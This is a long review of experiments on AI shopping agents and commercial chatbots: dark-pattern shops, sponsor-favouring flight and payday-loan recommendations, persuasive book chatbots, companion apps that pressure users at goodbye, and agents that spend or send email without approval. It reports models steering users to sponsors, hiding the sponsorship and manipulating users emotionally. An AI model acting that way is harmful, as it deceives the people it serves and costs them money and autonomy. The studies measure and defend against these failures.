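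Sellers can exploit these tendencies. When Allouah and colleagues had another model rewrite one product's description without inventing features, the product's market share rose by 2.7 to 5.6 percentage points on average, depending on which model was buying. Three-quarters of the rewrites made no significant difference, but one raised a phone cover's share by 23.6 points.

*LLM Consumer Behavior Theory* (Reusens, Goethals and Martens, 2026), a review with no new data, cites evidence that language models are more susceptible than people to nudges and that agents concentrate their purchases on a few products. Affonso, whose simulated market drew its position effect from tests like these, found that position bias caused most of the loss in consumer surplus. Surplus fell by 29.4% with position bias alone and by 37.1% with all four biases in the model.

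### Taking the first offer

*Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025), a simulation developed mainly at Microsoft, used agents on both sides of the market. Agents acting for customers searched for a restaurant or a contractor, messaged the businesses' agents, received offers and paid for one. A customer might want flautas, outdoor seating and live music. The researchers scored each order as the value of having the whole request met, minus the price. An order missing even one required item or amenity had no value, so the customer lost the price paid.

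The agents favoured the first offer they received, accepting it 60% to 100% of the time. GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5 accepted it every time in some conditions. The paper's abstract describes a 10- to 30-fold advantage for fast responses, but the advantage was smaller with GPT-4.1 in the contractor market, where it accepted 60% of first offers and 13.3% of third offers.

Position in the search results barely affected GPT-4.1 or Gemini 2.5 Flash here, although Allouah and colleagues found position effects in both models in a mock shop, where the model bought directly from the page. The difference may arise because the model here used the search results only to decide whom to contact. Order may matter most when the agent makes its final choice.

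Taking the first offer harms customers only if a later one is better. But customers' total welfare fell when the search returned 100 businesses instead of 3, by 4.3% with GPT-4o, 44% with GPT-5 (run with minimal reasoning) and 65.4% with Claude Sonnet 4. Most models contacted only a few businesses however many they saw. Bansal and colleagues suggest that agents contacted less suitable businesses and then accepted their early offers. When the search was set to return the three best matches, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash came close to the best possible result.

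Bansal and colleagues attribute the customers' losses to mistakes rather than conflicting incentives. But a seller can profit from the preference for early offers by investing in quick replies instead of better food.

The researchers also let businesses lie in their descriptions, for example by claiming fake awards, inventing reviews or warning of food poisoning at competitors. These claims had almost no effect on Claude Sonnet 4.5, but GPT-4o and two small open models, gpt-oss-20b and Qwen3-4B, were much easier to mislead.

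### Shops whose interests oppose the customer's

Real shops rarely need to lie to influence what customers buy, because they control what customers see first. *CAVEAT* (Li, Epperson and colleagues, 2026) tested how agents cope with this control in nine simulated marketplaces, including a general store, a food delivery service and a site for holiday lets. Each request combined firm requirements, such as a price limit, with preferences, such as wanting the lightest laptop. For each request, exactly one product met every requirement and was best on every preference.

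The agents did each task in two versions of the same marketplace. The products, prices and facts were identical, but one version added eight techniques that shops commonly use to steer people. The techniques promoted a randomly chosen set of products that never included the best one. Some of them are dark patterns, designs that get people, or agents acting for them, to choose what they would not choose if well informed. None of the techniques involved a false statement, and an agent could find every relevant fact before buying.

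Across five model families and 52 tasks, agents bought the best product in 78.6% of attempts in the neutral shops and 17.3% in the steering shops. The strongest configuration in that comparison, GPT-5.6 Sol with low reasoning effort, fell from 91.0% to 53.8%. The researchers also tested this model with each technique enabled separately on 20 tasks in the general store.

| Techniques enabled | What the shop does | Attempts in which the agent bought the best product |
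|---|---|---|
| None | Shows the same products neutrally | 100.0% |
| Sponsored placement | Gives paid-for products prominent positions | 63.3% |
| Preferential ranking | Lists the products it prefers first and buries others | 75.0% |
| Drip pricing | Reveals part of the cost late in the purchase | 83.3% |
| Any one of the other five | Uses discount claims, preselected extras, urgency, trust badges or obstruction | 90.0% to 98.3% |
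| All eight | Combines them | 51.7% |

Controlling what this model saw first affected it much more than creating urgency or making a product look like a bargain, which had little effect. The effect of sponsored placement is consistent with the small penalty Allouah and colleagues found for sponsored tags, because they compared products in the same position.

Li and colleagues traced the failures to three habits, one of which was stopping the search too early. When they moved one inferior product to a sponsored position near the top, agents opened its page in all 60 attempts, up from 45, and bought it in 48, up from none. The move did more than make the product easier to find, since agents had often opened its page before without buying it.

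Another habit was adding priorities the user hadn't stated. The researchers asked GPT-5.6 Sol for a laptop that was both light and long-lasting, and varied only which preference they mentioned first. Of the laptops it had inspected, it usually bought the one that was best on the preference mentioned first.

Agents also bought before confirming important facts, such as the full price. With drip pricing alone, GPT-5.6 Terra, a smaller model, made 35 poor purchases in 60 attempts, all of the product whose full price appeared late.

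Newer models did better. With all eight techniques and low reasoning effort, GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and GPT-5 almost never bought the best product in the general store, while GPT-5.5 did so in 11.7% of attempts and GPT-5.6 Sol in 51.7%. With high reasoning effort, Sol reached 90.0%. But with the catalogue expanded to 2,112 products over 88 pages of results, Sol with high effort bought the best product in none of 50 attempts in the steering shop, although it still did so in 90.0% of attempts in the neutral one. In the steering shop, it always stopped on the first page and bought something acceptable.

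### Making an agent harder to steer

Li and colleagues used these findings to build extra software around the agent. Before browsing, the agent writes a fixed record of the user's requirements, preferences and any stated priorities. Before buying, it can call a checking tool that prompts it to show, with evidence from the shop, that it has searched enough and that no missing fact could change the choice. They compared this software with a prompt that gave the agent similar advice.

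| Model and shop | Ordinary agent | With prompt | With new software |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Terra, general store | 11.7% | 30.0% | 66.7% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, 2,112 products | 0.0% | 13.3% | 80.0% |

The agent worked almost as long with the prompt as with the software, so extra effort alone doesn't explain the gain. In the large shop, it bought the best product 66.7% of the time with only the checking tool and 6.7% of the time with only the written record.

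A small open model, Qwen3.5-27B, gained little from the software and reached only 4.2%. After further training on examples of careful shopping by GPT-5.6 Sol, it reached 22.9% on tasks it hadn't trained on. People who run a small model on their own computer for privacy would therefore get less protection than those who use a leading one.

The software also made each purchase take 2.6 times as long, which gives a company that charges a flat fee another reason to skimp on checks.

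The percentages don't estimate how often agents fail in real shops. Few shops use all eight techniques at full strength, and few requests have a single best answer. The scoring is also strict, because choosing a product almost as good as the best one counts as a failure.

### When a company asks its agent to favour a sponsor

In those marketplaces, the agent's own instructions came only from the user. A company can also build the conflict into the agent's instructions. In *Ads in AI Chatbots?* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2026), 23 models played the assistant on a flight-booking site. The site's instructions suggested prioritising airlines that paid commission but left the decision to the model. The user asked for help choosing between two suitable flights, one of which was sponsored and cost nearly twice as much as the other.

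Eighteen of the 23 models recommended the expensive flight more than half the time. Grok 4.1 Fast did so in 83% of cases, Qwen3 Next in 70%, GPT-5.1 in 50%, Gemini 3 Pro in 37% and Claude 4.5 Opus in 28%. On average, the models recommended it to 64.1% of users whose occupation suggested a high income and 48.6% of those whose occupation suggested a low one.

The researchers also varied the commission from 1% to 20% and stated the user's wealth. They modelled the agent's choice as a weighted sum of the user's benefit and the company's, much like the earlier shoe example. Most models recommended the expensive flight less often when it would hurt the user more, but they responded inconsistently to the size of the commission. Unlike the agent in the shoe example, these models don't seem to have weighed the company's gain against the user's loss. Many favoured the sponsor because the instructions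 did. However, some models chose the sponsored flight almost every time, so a higher commission could hardly raise their rate further.

Telling a model to consider only the customer helped in many cases but not all. When the researchers added instructions about whose interests to serve, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5 Mini recommended the sponsored flight more often, even when the instructions mentioned only the customer. They often recommended it in over 90% of cases. Claude 4.5 Opus without extended thinking recommended it less often, whichever side the instructions favoured.

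In another test, the user asked to book with a particular airline that wasn't a sponsor. Grok 4.1 Fast always brought up the sponsored alternative, and GPT-5.1 did so in 81% to 94% of cases. The researchers found no false statements about the flights. But when models mentioned the alternative, they failed to disclose the sponsorship 65% of the time on average, and left out the price 21% of the time. Claude 4.5 Opus almost never praised the sponsored flight above the one requested, but it failed to disclose the sponsorship in at least 95% of cases.

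Larger models treated users better than smaller ones in the Claude and Gemini families and slightly better in the GPT family, but worse in the Grok, Qwen, DeepSeek and Llama families. More capable models search more carefully, which seems to help them resist the influence of a shop's layout, but whether they resist the company's own instructions depends more on whose interests the developer trained them to put first.

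*Just Ask for a Table* (Maier, Sopa and colleagues, 2026) repeated the flight test with ten open models and two older OpenAI models. The open models recommended the sponsored flight in 46.9% of cases on average, from 17% for Phi-4-mini to 81% for Qwen3.5-9B. GPT-3.5 Turbo did so in 61% of cases and GPT-4o in 45%.

When the user first asked for a neutral comparison table, the average fell to 1.0% for the open models and to zero for the OpenAI models. This defence takes little effort, but the user has to think of it. It also partly defeats the purpose of delegating, because a user who studies a table of flights is doing some of the comparison they had given to the agent.

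The repetition also showed that such measurements can depend heavily on what the judging model reads. Maier and colleagues at first found that models concealed sponsorship in only 3% of cases, although the original study had led them to expect about 96%. The judging model had been reading the agents' private reasoning, which mentioned the sponsors, as well as the answers users would see.

In the most direct test of harmful use, a user described financial distress to an assistant instructed to promote payday lenders, which offer short-term loans at very high interest. In the study by Wu and colleagues, GPT-5.1 recommended a payday loan in 71% of cases. In the repetition, the two OpenAI models recommended one in all 200 trials, and the open models did in 958 of 1,000.

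Maier and colleagues counted any reply that contained a lender's name or a phrase such as "payday loan", even if it advised against borrowing. After inspecting 30 replies from their promotion tests, they estimated the overcount at below 2%. That sample is too small to support the estimate, because the true error rate could be nearly 10% even if all 30 replies were counted correctly. Even so, the result suggests that these models' safety training did little to stop a company from using them to promote harmful loans.

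### Steering through the agent's questions

An agent can also steer a purchase through the questions it asks before recommending anything. Li (2026) tested this in *Selective Elicitation as a Commercial Influence Channel*, a separate project from CAVEAT. One model asked the user a question, and another saw the answer and chose between two products without knowing which one had a sponsor.

Suppose headphones A have better noise cancellation, headphones B are more comfortable, and both have equally good batteries. The agent asks, "Which matters more, comfort or battery life?" A user who cares most about noise cancellation, then comfort, then battery life will truthfully answer "comfort". The agent then recommends B, which is consistent with the user's answer even though A suits this user better.

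GPT-6 Sol wrote the questions for the same 40 cases under three sets of instructions. With neutral instructions, the second model picked the sponsored product in 40% of cases. The figure was also 40% when the instructions mentioned that the platform would benefit from a sale but told GPT-6 Sol to remain helpful. It rose to 70% when the instructions explicitly told GPT-6 Sol to leave out the rival's main strength. These biased questions left the simulated user worse off in 12 cases and better off in none.

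A mild incentive had no effect here, although a mild suggestion swayed many of the models that booked flights. GPT-6 Sol is newer than those models, but its task was also different, so the comparison doesn't show that newer models are better at resisting such influence.

The biased questions were hard to detect from the recommendations. A third model judged 20 recommendations and found all of them consistent with the user's answers. When it also judged whether the questions had covered the main trade-off, it found that none had. Someone checking an agent for steering would therefore need to read the whole conversation and know what the agent could have asked.

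### From a poor choice to harm

Li invented the preferences that determine whether a simulated user is worse off, and warns that a lower score isn't a measured loss of welfare. The other simulated shops have the same limitation. Their customers are short descriptions, so nobody pays the higher price, wears the uncomfortable headphones or returns them. These simulations can show that an agent failed to follow the stated preferences, but not how much a real person would have minded.

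The agents in CAVEAT bought products without asking for approval, but a real purchase may involve a person who can stop it. An approval step like those in Muse and dots would let some users reject a poor choice.

These studies also don't show how well people would have chosen in the same shops. Allouah and colleagues note that human shoppers also favour products with high positions and endorsements, but they didn't compare the agents with people. An agent that chose the best product only 17% of the time would still do better than a person who found it 10% of the time.

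Most of the tasks require a purchase, as in El and Zou's sales contests, so the evidence on choice is mainly about steering between products, and there is little on excessive buying.

### How much agents spend

Overspending is easier to identify when the customer has a fixed amount of money. When users could afford only the cheaper of two flights, the models Wu and colleagues tested still recommended the expensive one in 21.4% of cases on average. When users couldn't afford either flight, the average rose to 31.5%. Among these users, Grok 4.1 Fast with reasoning turned on recommended the expensive flight to 93.3% of those with low-status occupations and all of those with high-status occupations. The models only recommended flights and didn't buy them, and a bank might decline the payment, but an agent with access to a credit card could put the user into debt.

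Some agents overspend even when no sponsor is involved. Bansal and colleagues examined seven runs by Qwen3-14B in the restaurant and contractor markets and found that it sometimes bought excessively, with no apparent basis for its choices. It also confused its role and ended tasks without paying, so a lack of ability explains the overspending better than a tendency to consume. Bansal and colleagues didn't report the same failure in the leading models.

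Negotiation creates another risk, because the agent has to decide when a price is too high. *When Agents Shop for You* (Alavi and Nozari, 2026) cites a 2025 study by Zhu and colleagues in which language models negotiated consumer purchases with one another. The models varied widely in performance, and some deals involved overspending or unreasonable terms.

Alavi and Nozari studied what happens when the user gives the agent no maximum price. A buying agent shopped for headphones by talking to a seller's agent for up to four turns. In one condition, the buying agent received only a description of its user, such as a graduate student on a tight budget or an audiophile with an expensive stereo. The researchers had assigned each description a maximum price between $50 and $500 but did not show it to the agent in this condition. In the other, the agent received the maximum price with instructions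 to keep it secret. A third agent then read the conversation and estimated the most the buyer would pay.

With descriptions, the estimate rose by $1.00 for every $1 increase in the assigned maximum, compared with only $0.21 with secret numbers. Removing the user's job, lifestyle and other personal details from the conversation hardly changed the $1.00 figure, because the agent's questions also revealed what kind of user it was acting for. For example, an agent acting for the student asked whether a better pair was worth another $40, a question an agent acting for an audiophile had little reason to ask.

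This is evidence that information leaked, not that buyers overspent. The seller had a fixed price list and never used the estimate to charge more, but a real seller that practised surveillance pricing could. The comparison is also imperfect because only the agent with a number was told to keep anything secret, so the description wasn't the only difference. Claude Haiku 4.5 also played every role, so the agent that made the estimates may have shared the buyer's assumptions about what a student or a consultant would pay.

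In one published conversation, the student's agent first chose headphones at $49.99, close to the assigned maximum of $50. After asking about comfort over long study sessions, it began to consider a pair at $89.99. The phrase "a very tight budget" left the agent to decide what the student could afford, whereas a numeric limit would have ruled out the second pair.

### Gambling with play money

Gambling tests spending more directly because the agent can stop at any time, and stopping is often the best choice. In *Can Large Language Models Develop Gambling Addiction?* (2025, revised November 2026), Lee, Shin and colleagues gave six models $100 of play money and a slot machine. The models were Claude 3.5 Haiku, Gemini 2.5 Flash, OpenAI's GPT-4.1-mini and GPT-4o-mini, and two open models, Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B. A bet won 30% of the time and paid three times the stake, so each dollar bet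 returned 90 cents on average. With those odds, stopping at once gave the highest expected balance.

In half the games, every bet was $10, and in the other half, the model could bet anything from $5 to $100. With fixed bets, between 0% and 3.1% of games ended in bankruptcy, depending on the model. Every model went bankrupt more often when it could choose its bets, in 5% to 72% of games. Llama-3.1-8B had the largest increase, from 0.4% to 72.3%.

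When the models could choose how much to bet, they also chased their losses. After one loss, the share of their remaining money that they bet rose by 58% on average. When the bet was fixed, that share rose by 10%, simply because a $10 bet is a larger share of $90 than of $100.

**Self-set profit goals.** In each round of a second game, the models could leave with their money or take one of three gambles that lost money on average. About 36% of games ended in bankruptcy when the prompt asked the model to set its own profit goal, compared with about 19% when it didn't. Telling the model to maximise its reward made no difference by itself.

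The goals didn't work as stopping points. The models raised their target during play in almost half the games with a goal prompt, compared with 11% to 17% of games without one. With a goal, they also chose the riskiest gamble more often, although it had the same expected loss as the safest one. The bankruptcy rate rose for all six models, by 0.3 to 33 percentage points.

Lee and colleagues tested whether free bets led to more bankruptcies only because they could be larger. They gave three of the models the same maximum bet in both conditions, set at $10, $30, $50 or $70. The model had to stake the maximum every round in the fixed-bet condition, but could stake any amount up to it in the free-bet condition. Free bets still led to more bankruptcies at every maximum, by 7.3 to 45.3 percentage points.

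This seems odd, because the models that could choose their bet size were free to stake less. GPT-4o-mini's results suggest why. With a $70 maximum, it bet only about $15 to $20 at a time but played for 17 to 20 rounds, and many moderate bets on a losing game eventually used up its money.

A further test with Llama-3.1-8B separated choosing a bet from changing it. The maximum was $70 in the first three conditions.

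| Betting rule | Games ending in bankruptcy |
|---|---|
| $70 every round | 2.0% |
| Model chooses one bet and keeps it | 5.0% |
| Model chooses again every round | 85.0% |
| Model chooses again every round, up to $100 | 80.0% |

The difference came from the freedom to choose again after a loss, but the rules may explain part of its size. A model that loses $70 has only $30 left, less than the next fixed bet, which may discourage or prevent it from continuing. In a related comparison, the model placed no bet in 44 of 100 fixed-bet games. This is less of a concern with the $10 maximum, where free bets also caused more bankruptcies.

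For the two open models, Llama and Gemma, the researchers could also examine the internal activity behind each bet. They used a sparse autoencoder, which breaks this activity down into many separate features. From these features, they could predict habits such as loss-chasing in games they hadn't used to fit the predictions, even after controlling for the model's balance and the round number.

The evidence is correlational, since a feature can reflect a risky decision without causing it. When the researchers altered the predictive features, the bets didn't change. In a separate test, they took the average difference in activity between rounds with high and low bets and added it to the model's internal state. This changed how much both models bet, more clearly in Gemma, but it doesn't show that the researchers had found a mechanism of addiction. The link between features and risky habits also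 differed between games.

Lee and colleagues use "addiction-like" only for behaviour that resembles clinical signs of problem gambling, such as chasing losses and raising goals during play. They don't claim that the models feel craving, withdrawal or distress. Each game started with a new $100, so the study didn't track whether a habit developed over time, as addiction does in people. The models may have been reproducing patterns from human writing about gamblers. Showing them an example of a player who raised the stakes had little effect, but that doesn't rule out an influence from their training.

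All six models are small or old by late 2026 standards, and the study doesn't show whether newer ones do better. An instruction to maximise expected value reduced the gap between free and fixed bets in every model that received it, so the behaviour depended partly on how the researchers described the task.

The models were also placing the bets themselves, and no person's money was at stake. This is a different problem from a chatbot that encourages a person to gamble, but it would matter to someone who gave an agent £100 and told it to double the money. That user would need a limit on total losses. A limit on each bet wouldn't protect them, because GPT-4o-mini lost its money through bets well below the maximum.

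## Experiments with people: persuasion and prolonged use

Simulated shoppers don't enjoy or regret purchases, so to find out whether AI changes what people choose or how they feel, researchers have to recruit people and, ideally, assign them at random to different versions of a product. The strongest experiments involve chatbots that recommend books or offer company. A few small studies have let people delegate a real task to an AI agent.

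### Selling books by conversation

*Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026) reports two experiments with 2,012 people in the United States who regularly read eBooks. The researchers preregistered both, recording their hypotheses and planned analysis in advance. Each participant searched a catalogue of 5,495 Kindle titles and picked one to receive free. The software secretly and randomly marked one in five of the displayed books as sponsored, so sponsored books were on average as good as the others.

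One group used an ordinary search page with two sponsored books at the top of every ten results. The other four talked to a chatbot that ran on one of five leading models and put sponsored books first. In one of these groups, the chatbot described all books neutrally. In the other three, it was told to persuade people to choose the sponsored books. One of those three groups also received a warning and saw "Sponsored" labels, and in another, the chatbot was told to hide what it was doing.

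| What participants used | Chose a sponsored book | 95% confidence interval | Detection score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search page, sponsored books on top | 22.4% | 18.3% to 26.5% | 2.9% |
| Neutral chatbot, sponsored books first | 26.8% | 22.5% to 31.2% | 3.6% |
| Persuasive chatbot | 61.2% | 56.4% to 65.9% | 17.9% |
| Persuasive chatbot with warning and labels | 55.5% | 50.6% to 60.4% | 35.1% |
| Persuasive chatbot that hid its intent | 40.7% | 35.9% to 45.5% | 9.5% |

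A person choosing at random would pick a sponsored book 20% of the time. People using the search page picked one no more often than that, within the margin of error, and replacing the page with a neutral chatbot made no significant difference. But compared with the neutral chatbot, the persuasive one won over nearly half of the people who would otherwise have chosen an unsponsored book.

The chatbots did this partly by disparaging the unsponsored books. They wrote on average 67 more words about a sponsored book than about an unsponsored one, and they often described the unsponsored books flatly or added caveats. Readers were more likely to choose a sponsored book in conversations with more of this disparagement, and the correlation was stronger than for praise or for tailoring the pitch to the reader. The models chose their own tactics, so the correlation may not be causal. The chatbots rarely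 made outright false claims.

Salvi and colleagues found no significant differences between the five models, but each had only about 80 participants per condition, too few to detect a modest difference. One of the five, Claude Opus 4.5, usually did not favour sponsors when Wu and colleagues' booking site merely suggested it, so a model that does not follow a suggestion may still follow a direct instruction.

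### Labels and what people notice

The warning and labels lowered the rate of sponsored choices by 5.7 percentage points, which was not statistically significant. This doesn't prove that labels are useless, because the researchers chose a sample size to detect a difference of about 10 points, and their standard errors are compatible with anything from a reduction of about 12 points to an increase of 1. They also tested the labelled version three weeks after the unlabelled one, as part of the second experiment, so participants weren't assigned to the two versions purely at random. Even a reduction of 12 points would leave the labelled chatbot far more persuasive than the neutral one. "Sponsored" tags also had only a small effect on AI shoppers.

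After choosing, participants reported whether they had noticed any bias and which books the system had favoured. The detection score is the average share of each participant's named books that were sponsored, counting anyone who noticed no bias as zero. Most participants scored zero. Only 22.3% of those who used the openly persuasive chatbot noticed any bias, although 80.1% of the books named by those who did were sponsored.

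People who received a warning and saw labels scored only 35.1%, which seems odd. Salvi and colleagues suggest that participants saw the label without connecting it to the chatbot's arguments. Some may also have thought that promotion isn't bias if the shop admits to it.

In *The Siren Song of LLMs*, Shi, Xiao and colleagues (2025) studied which kinds of chatbot manipulation people recognise. They showed 34 participants eleven scenarios, each with one manipulative chatbot reply and one neutral reply, and asked what they thought of both. Participants readily objected to replies that claimed false authority, pushed a commercial agenda or pried into private matters. They often missed flattery, politeness and long-windedness, or took them for normal chatbot behaviour, especially when they were concentrating on a task or doubted their own judgment.

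Most participants who recognised a dark pattern resisted it, but some accepted or even preferred the manipulative reply because it was comforting, convenient or entertaining. Participants also disagreed about whether to blame the company, the model or the user. They saw a neutral reply beside each manipulative one. Real users don't have that comparison, so they probably notice dark patterns less often.

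### A book or a dollar

Salvi and colleagues let each participant keep the book or trade it for $1. If the chatbot had pushed people into choosing books they didn't want, more of them should have taken the money. The share who kept the book ranged from 30.3% to 38.7% across groups, and the differences were not significant. The researchers conclude that the persuasive chatbots created real conviction.

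The result is evidence that people don't give in to a pitch and immediately regret it. It is much weaker evidence that steering is harmless, because the experiment made a large loss unlikely. Each sponsored book was picked at random from the five that best matched the chatbot's search, so a steered reader usually got something about as suitable. A real advertiser may be paying to sell a book that is worse or more expensive.

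The offer is also a crude measure of value because it shows only whether a person values the book at more or less than $1. Someone whose valuation fell from $6 to $3 would still keep the book. Most people took the dollar although the average book in the catalogue cost $7.40, which suggests they never cared much about their choice. An enthusiastic pitch can also raise the price a person would accept for a book, even though the book is no better to read.

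The researchers then revealed which books were sponsored and repeated the offer. The share who kept their book fell by about 5 percentage points in each group with a persuasive chatbot, or roughly one in seven of those who had kept it. It fell by 3.2 points with the neutral chatbot and by an insignificant 1.2 points with the search page. The pitch may have inflated the book's value, or people may have been annoyed at having been manipulated. The drop was just as large among those who had seen labels all along.

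The experiments didn't measure whether participants enjoyed the books they chose. Because of a logistical problem after the experiments, the researchers paid participants each book's price in cash instead. Participants had expected a real book when they chose, so this doesn't undermine the choices. But each participant picked exactly one free book, so the experiments couldn't show whether persuasion makes people buy more or spend beyond their means.

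Chatbot users were more satisfied with the experience than search page users, even when the chatbot was steering them, but they weren't more confident that the book suited them. In *LLM Agent Meets Agentic AI* (2025), 40 people shopped with Amazon's assistant Rufus and rated their chosen products 4.5 out of 5. This high rating is ambiguous because people can be satisfied even when a chatbot is steering them.

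### How companion apps respond to a goodbye

Excess can also take the form of prolonged use. Companion apps offer AI characters for friendship, romance or emotional support, and most earn money from advertising, subscriptions or extras, so they gain when people stay longer. De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025), in *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, studied what these apps do when a user says goodbye. Across three sets of chatbot conversations, users said goodbye in between 11.5% and 23.2% of them, and people who had exchanged more messages were more likely to do so. Goodbyes are useful to researchers because they show that the person wants to stop.

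The researchers tested six popular apps. They ran 200 conversations on each app, in which GPT-4o played the user for four exchanges and then sent a prewritten goodbye. Two of the researchers checked whether the app's reply used emotional pressure.

| App | Replies that used emotional pressure |
|---|---|
| PolyBuzz | 59.0% |
| Talkie | 57.0% |
| Replika | 31.0% |
| Character.ai | 26.5% |
| Chai | 13.5% |
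| Flourish | 0% |

The paper's headline figure of 37% is the average for the first five apps. Including Flourish, a wellness app run by a public benefit corporation, lowers the average to 31%. In the abstract, the 1,200 goodbyes are described as real, although a model and a script produced them. The apps' replies were real and came after very short conversations, so the apps applied pressure even without a long relationship.

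The audit can't show why the apps behave this way. Their makers may have trained the models for engagement or written the behaviour into the characters' instructions, or the models may have learned it from fiction and romantic dialogue. Irvine and colleagues had tested engagement rewards on Chai two years earlier, yet Chai had the lowest rate of the five commercial apps, so such rewards don't necessarily produce this tactic.

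De Freitas and colleagues had 1,161 adults chat with a companion called Jessie for 15 minutes and then say goodbye. The researchers chose Jessie's reply at random from a neutral farewell and five kinds of pressure to stay, copied from the apps. Participants knew they could leave after the reply. In a separate experiment, 1,137 people each read one of these replies (the neutral one was slightly different) and rated how likely they would be to quit an app that sent it.

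| Reply to the goodbye | Extra time in chat | Extra messages sent | Intent to quit (0 to 100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral farewell | 16 seconds | 0.2 | 46 |
| Hint of something more to say | 98 seconds | 3.6 | 43 |
| Refusal to let the user go | 63 seconds | 1.6 | 74 |
| Demand for an answer | 55 seconds | 1.5 | 60 |
| "You're leaving already?" | 43 seconds | 1.0 | 48 |
| Plea not to abandon the character | 42 seconds | 0.9 | 70 |

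All five kinds of pressure kept people in the chat longer. The paper describes the largest effect as up to 14 times as many messages as after a neutral farewell, but that ratio is large because people who received the neutral farewell sent almost none. The most effective reply added about three messages and 82 seconds to the chat.

The hint kept people chatting by making them curious, while the other replies made some people angry enough to write back, usually briefly. Enjoyment didn't explain why people stayed. The researchers read 250 of the conversations that continued. In three-quarters of them, the person said again that they wanted to leave, and many stayed to be polite. One person promised to come back "after 8:00 pm EST" even though the character had grabbed them by the arm. Another experiment, with 1,160 people, found that the hint worked as well after five minutes of chat as after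 fifteen, and that it raised curiosity but not enjoyment.

In Kleinberg and colleagues' model, a session has a second phase in which only impulse keeps a person going. Use after a goodbye is close to this phase, and the experiment shows that a single sentence can prolong it.

When a character pleaded or refused to let people go, they became much more willing to quit the app and to warn others about it. Hinting that it had something more to say kept people longest but had no such effect. Customers' dislike of clingy characters may lead companies to drop the clumsiest tactics, but it would give them little reason to drop the most effective one. The experiments lasted a single session and didn't measure wellbeing, so they show that pressure delays people who want to leave, but not what months of it would do.

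### Four weeks of daily conversation

*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports a longer experiment. A team from the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI asked participants to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. The team randomly assigned them to text, a neutral voice or a more expressive "engaging" voice, and to personal topics, impersonal topics or topics of their own choice. Participants could use ChatGPT for longer than the minimum if they wanted.

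The study randomly assigned the type of chatbot and the topic but not how heavily people used the chatbot, so it supports conclusions about cause only for type and topic. The table lists these separately from heavy use. Each figure is a difference in points on the scale at the end of the study, adjusted for participants' starting scores.

| Outcome and scale | Neutral voice instead of text (randomised) | Engaging voice instead of text (randomised) | Heavier daily use, by one standard deviation (correlation) |
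|---|---|---|---|
| Loneliness, 1 to 4 | −0.04 | −0.03 | +0.03 |
| Time with other people, 0 to 5 | no clear difference | no clear difference | −0.05 |
| Emotional dependence on the chatbot, 1 to 5 | −0.07 | −0.11 | +0.10 |
| Problematic use, 1 to 5 | −0.03 | −0.04 | +0.04 |

People who used the chatbot more ended up lonelier and more dependent on it, and they socialised less. Heavy use may have caused this, or people whose month was going badly may have turned to the chatbot more often. Adjusting for loneliness at the start helps but can't rule out the second explanation.

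The differences between the randomly assigned groups are more reliable evidence of cause, but still imperfect. The researchers adjusted them for the time people spent, and the voice affected that time. People averaged 6.2 minutes a day with the engaging voice and 4.4 with text, so comparing people with equal use partly undoes the randomisation. Only 981 of the 2,539 people who enrolled completed the study and met its rules, and those who dropped out may have differed from those who stayed. All the effects are very small.

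Even so, the results don't support a simple link between engagement and harm. People spent the most time with the engaging voice, but at equal levels of use they depended on it less than on text. Among heavy users, impersonal topics, which are closer to what people ask of an assistant, were associated with greater dependence. Fang and colleagues suggest that some people may come to rely on a chatbot for decisions instead of comfort, but they didn't test this.

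On average, participants became slightly less lonely over the four weeks and spent slightly less time with other people. Every participant used a chatbot, so the trial can't show whether ChatGPT caused either change or something else did, such as the season.

In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) randomised how much an AI seeks a relationship with the user, a feature that a company might use to increase engagement. They adjusted the internal activity of an open model, Llama-3.1-70B (the "steering" in the title), to create five versions ranging from colder to warmer. For four weeks, 2,028 British adults talked to one version for five to ten minutes every weekday. Another 1,506 had a single conversation and returned a month later.

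In the first session, people rated the warm versions 11 points more engaging than the cold ones on a 100-point scale. By the twentieth, the gap had shrunk to 4 points, but people had become more attached. Those with a warm version felt 6 points sadder on average when conversations ended, and this gap grew over the month. They didn't find the warm versions more helpful, and four weeks of use brought no discernible benefit to their psychological or social health.

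Kirk and colleagues describe this as a separation of wanting from liking, a pattern that psychologists also see in addiction. It is a warning sign, but the participants' health didn't measurably suffer. A company that judges its model during training by ratings from first conversations would overestimate how much people will like its warmth a month later. The appeal peaked at moderate warmth, so making a model warmer beyond that point would please users less.

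### Delegating a real task

All these participants talked to an AI and then decided for themselves. In Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026), AI agents bought and sold people's belongings without asking them to approve each deal. Claude first interviewed 69 Anthropic employees for less than ten minutes each about what they wanted to buy and sell. Each employee's agent then had $100 to spend and a week to haggle with the other agents. The agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000, and the employees met to exchange the goods.

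Participants were broadly satisfied, and 46% said they would pay for such a service. One agent bought its user the same model of snowboard that he already owned. The purchase fit his preferences but added nothing, because he had no use for a second one and the agent lacked that information.

The company also ran three parallel markets without carrying out the deals. In two of them, it randomly gave some people a weaker model, Claude Haiku 4.5, instead of Claude Opus 4.5. For the same item, Opus paid $2.45 less as a buyer and earned $2.68 more as a seller, when the median price was $12. People didn't notice the difference and rated the two models' deals as equally fair. Of 28 people who had each model once, 11 preferred the weaker model's results. The losses were hypothetical, and the participants were colleagues trading with their employer's money in a market without advertisers. But they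 could see the results when they judged the deals, which suggests that users reviewing their own purchases would also miss a loss of this size.

People object when an agent acts without permission. Pochampally, An and Chen (2026), in *Assistant or Actor?*, watched 20 computer science students use OpenClaw, an open-source agent, for five everyday tasks, including writing and sending an email to a professor. All 20 complained that it sent the email without showing it to them first, including one who admitted telling it to send the email once it was written. On a scale from 1 to 5, the students' wish for an approval step averaged 4.65 for the email and no more than 2.85 for any other task.

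The researchers call this "delegation regret", the feeling that an agent went too far even though it did the job well. Students also rated the email the least successful task, so some of the regret may have been about quality. They were more relaxed when the agent checked which coursework file to submit. The stakes were higher, but they could check the answer before acting on it. The students gave their reactions within a 45-minute session, and none of the tasks involved a purchase.

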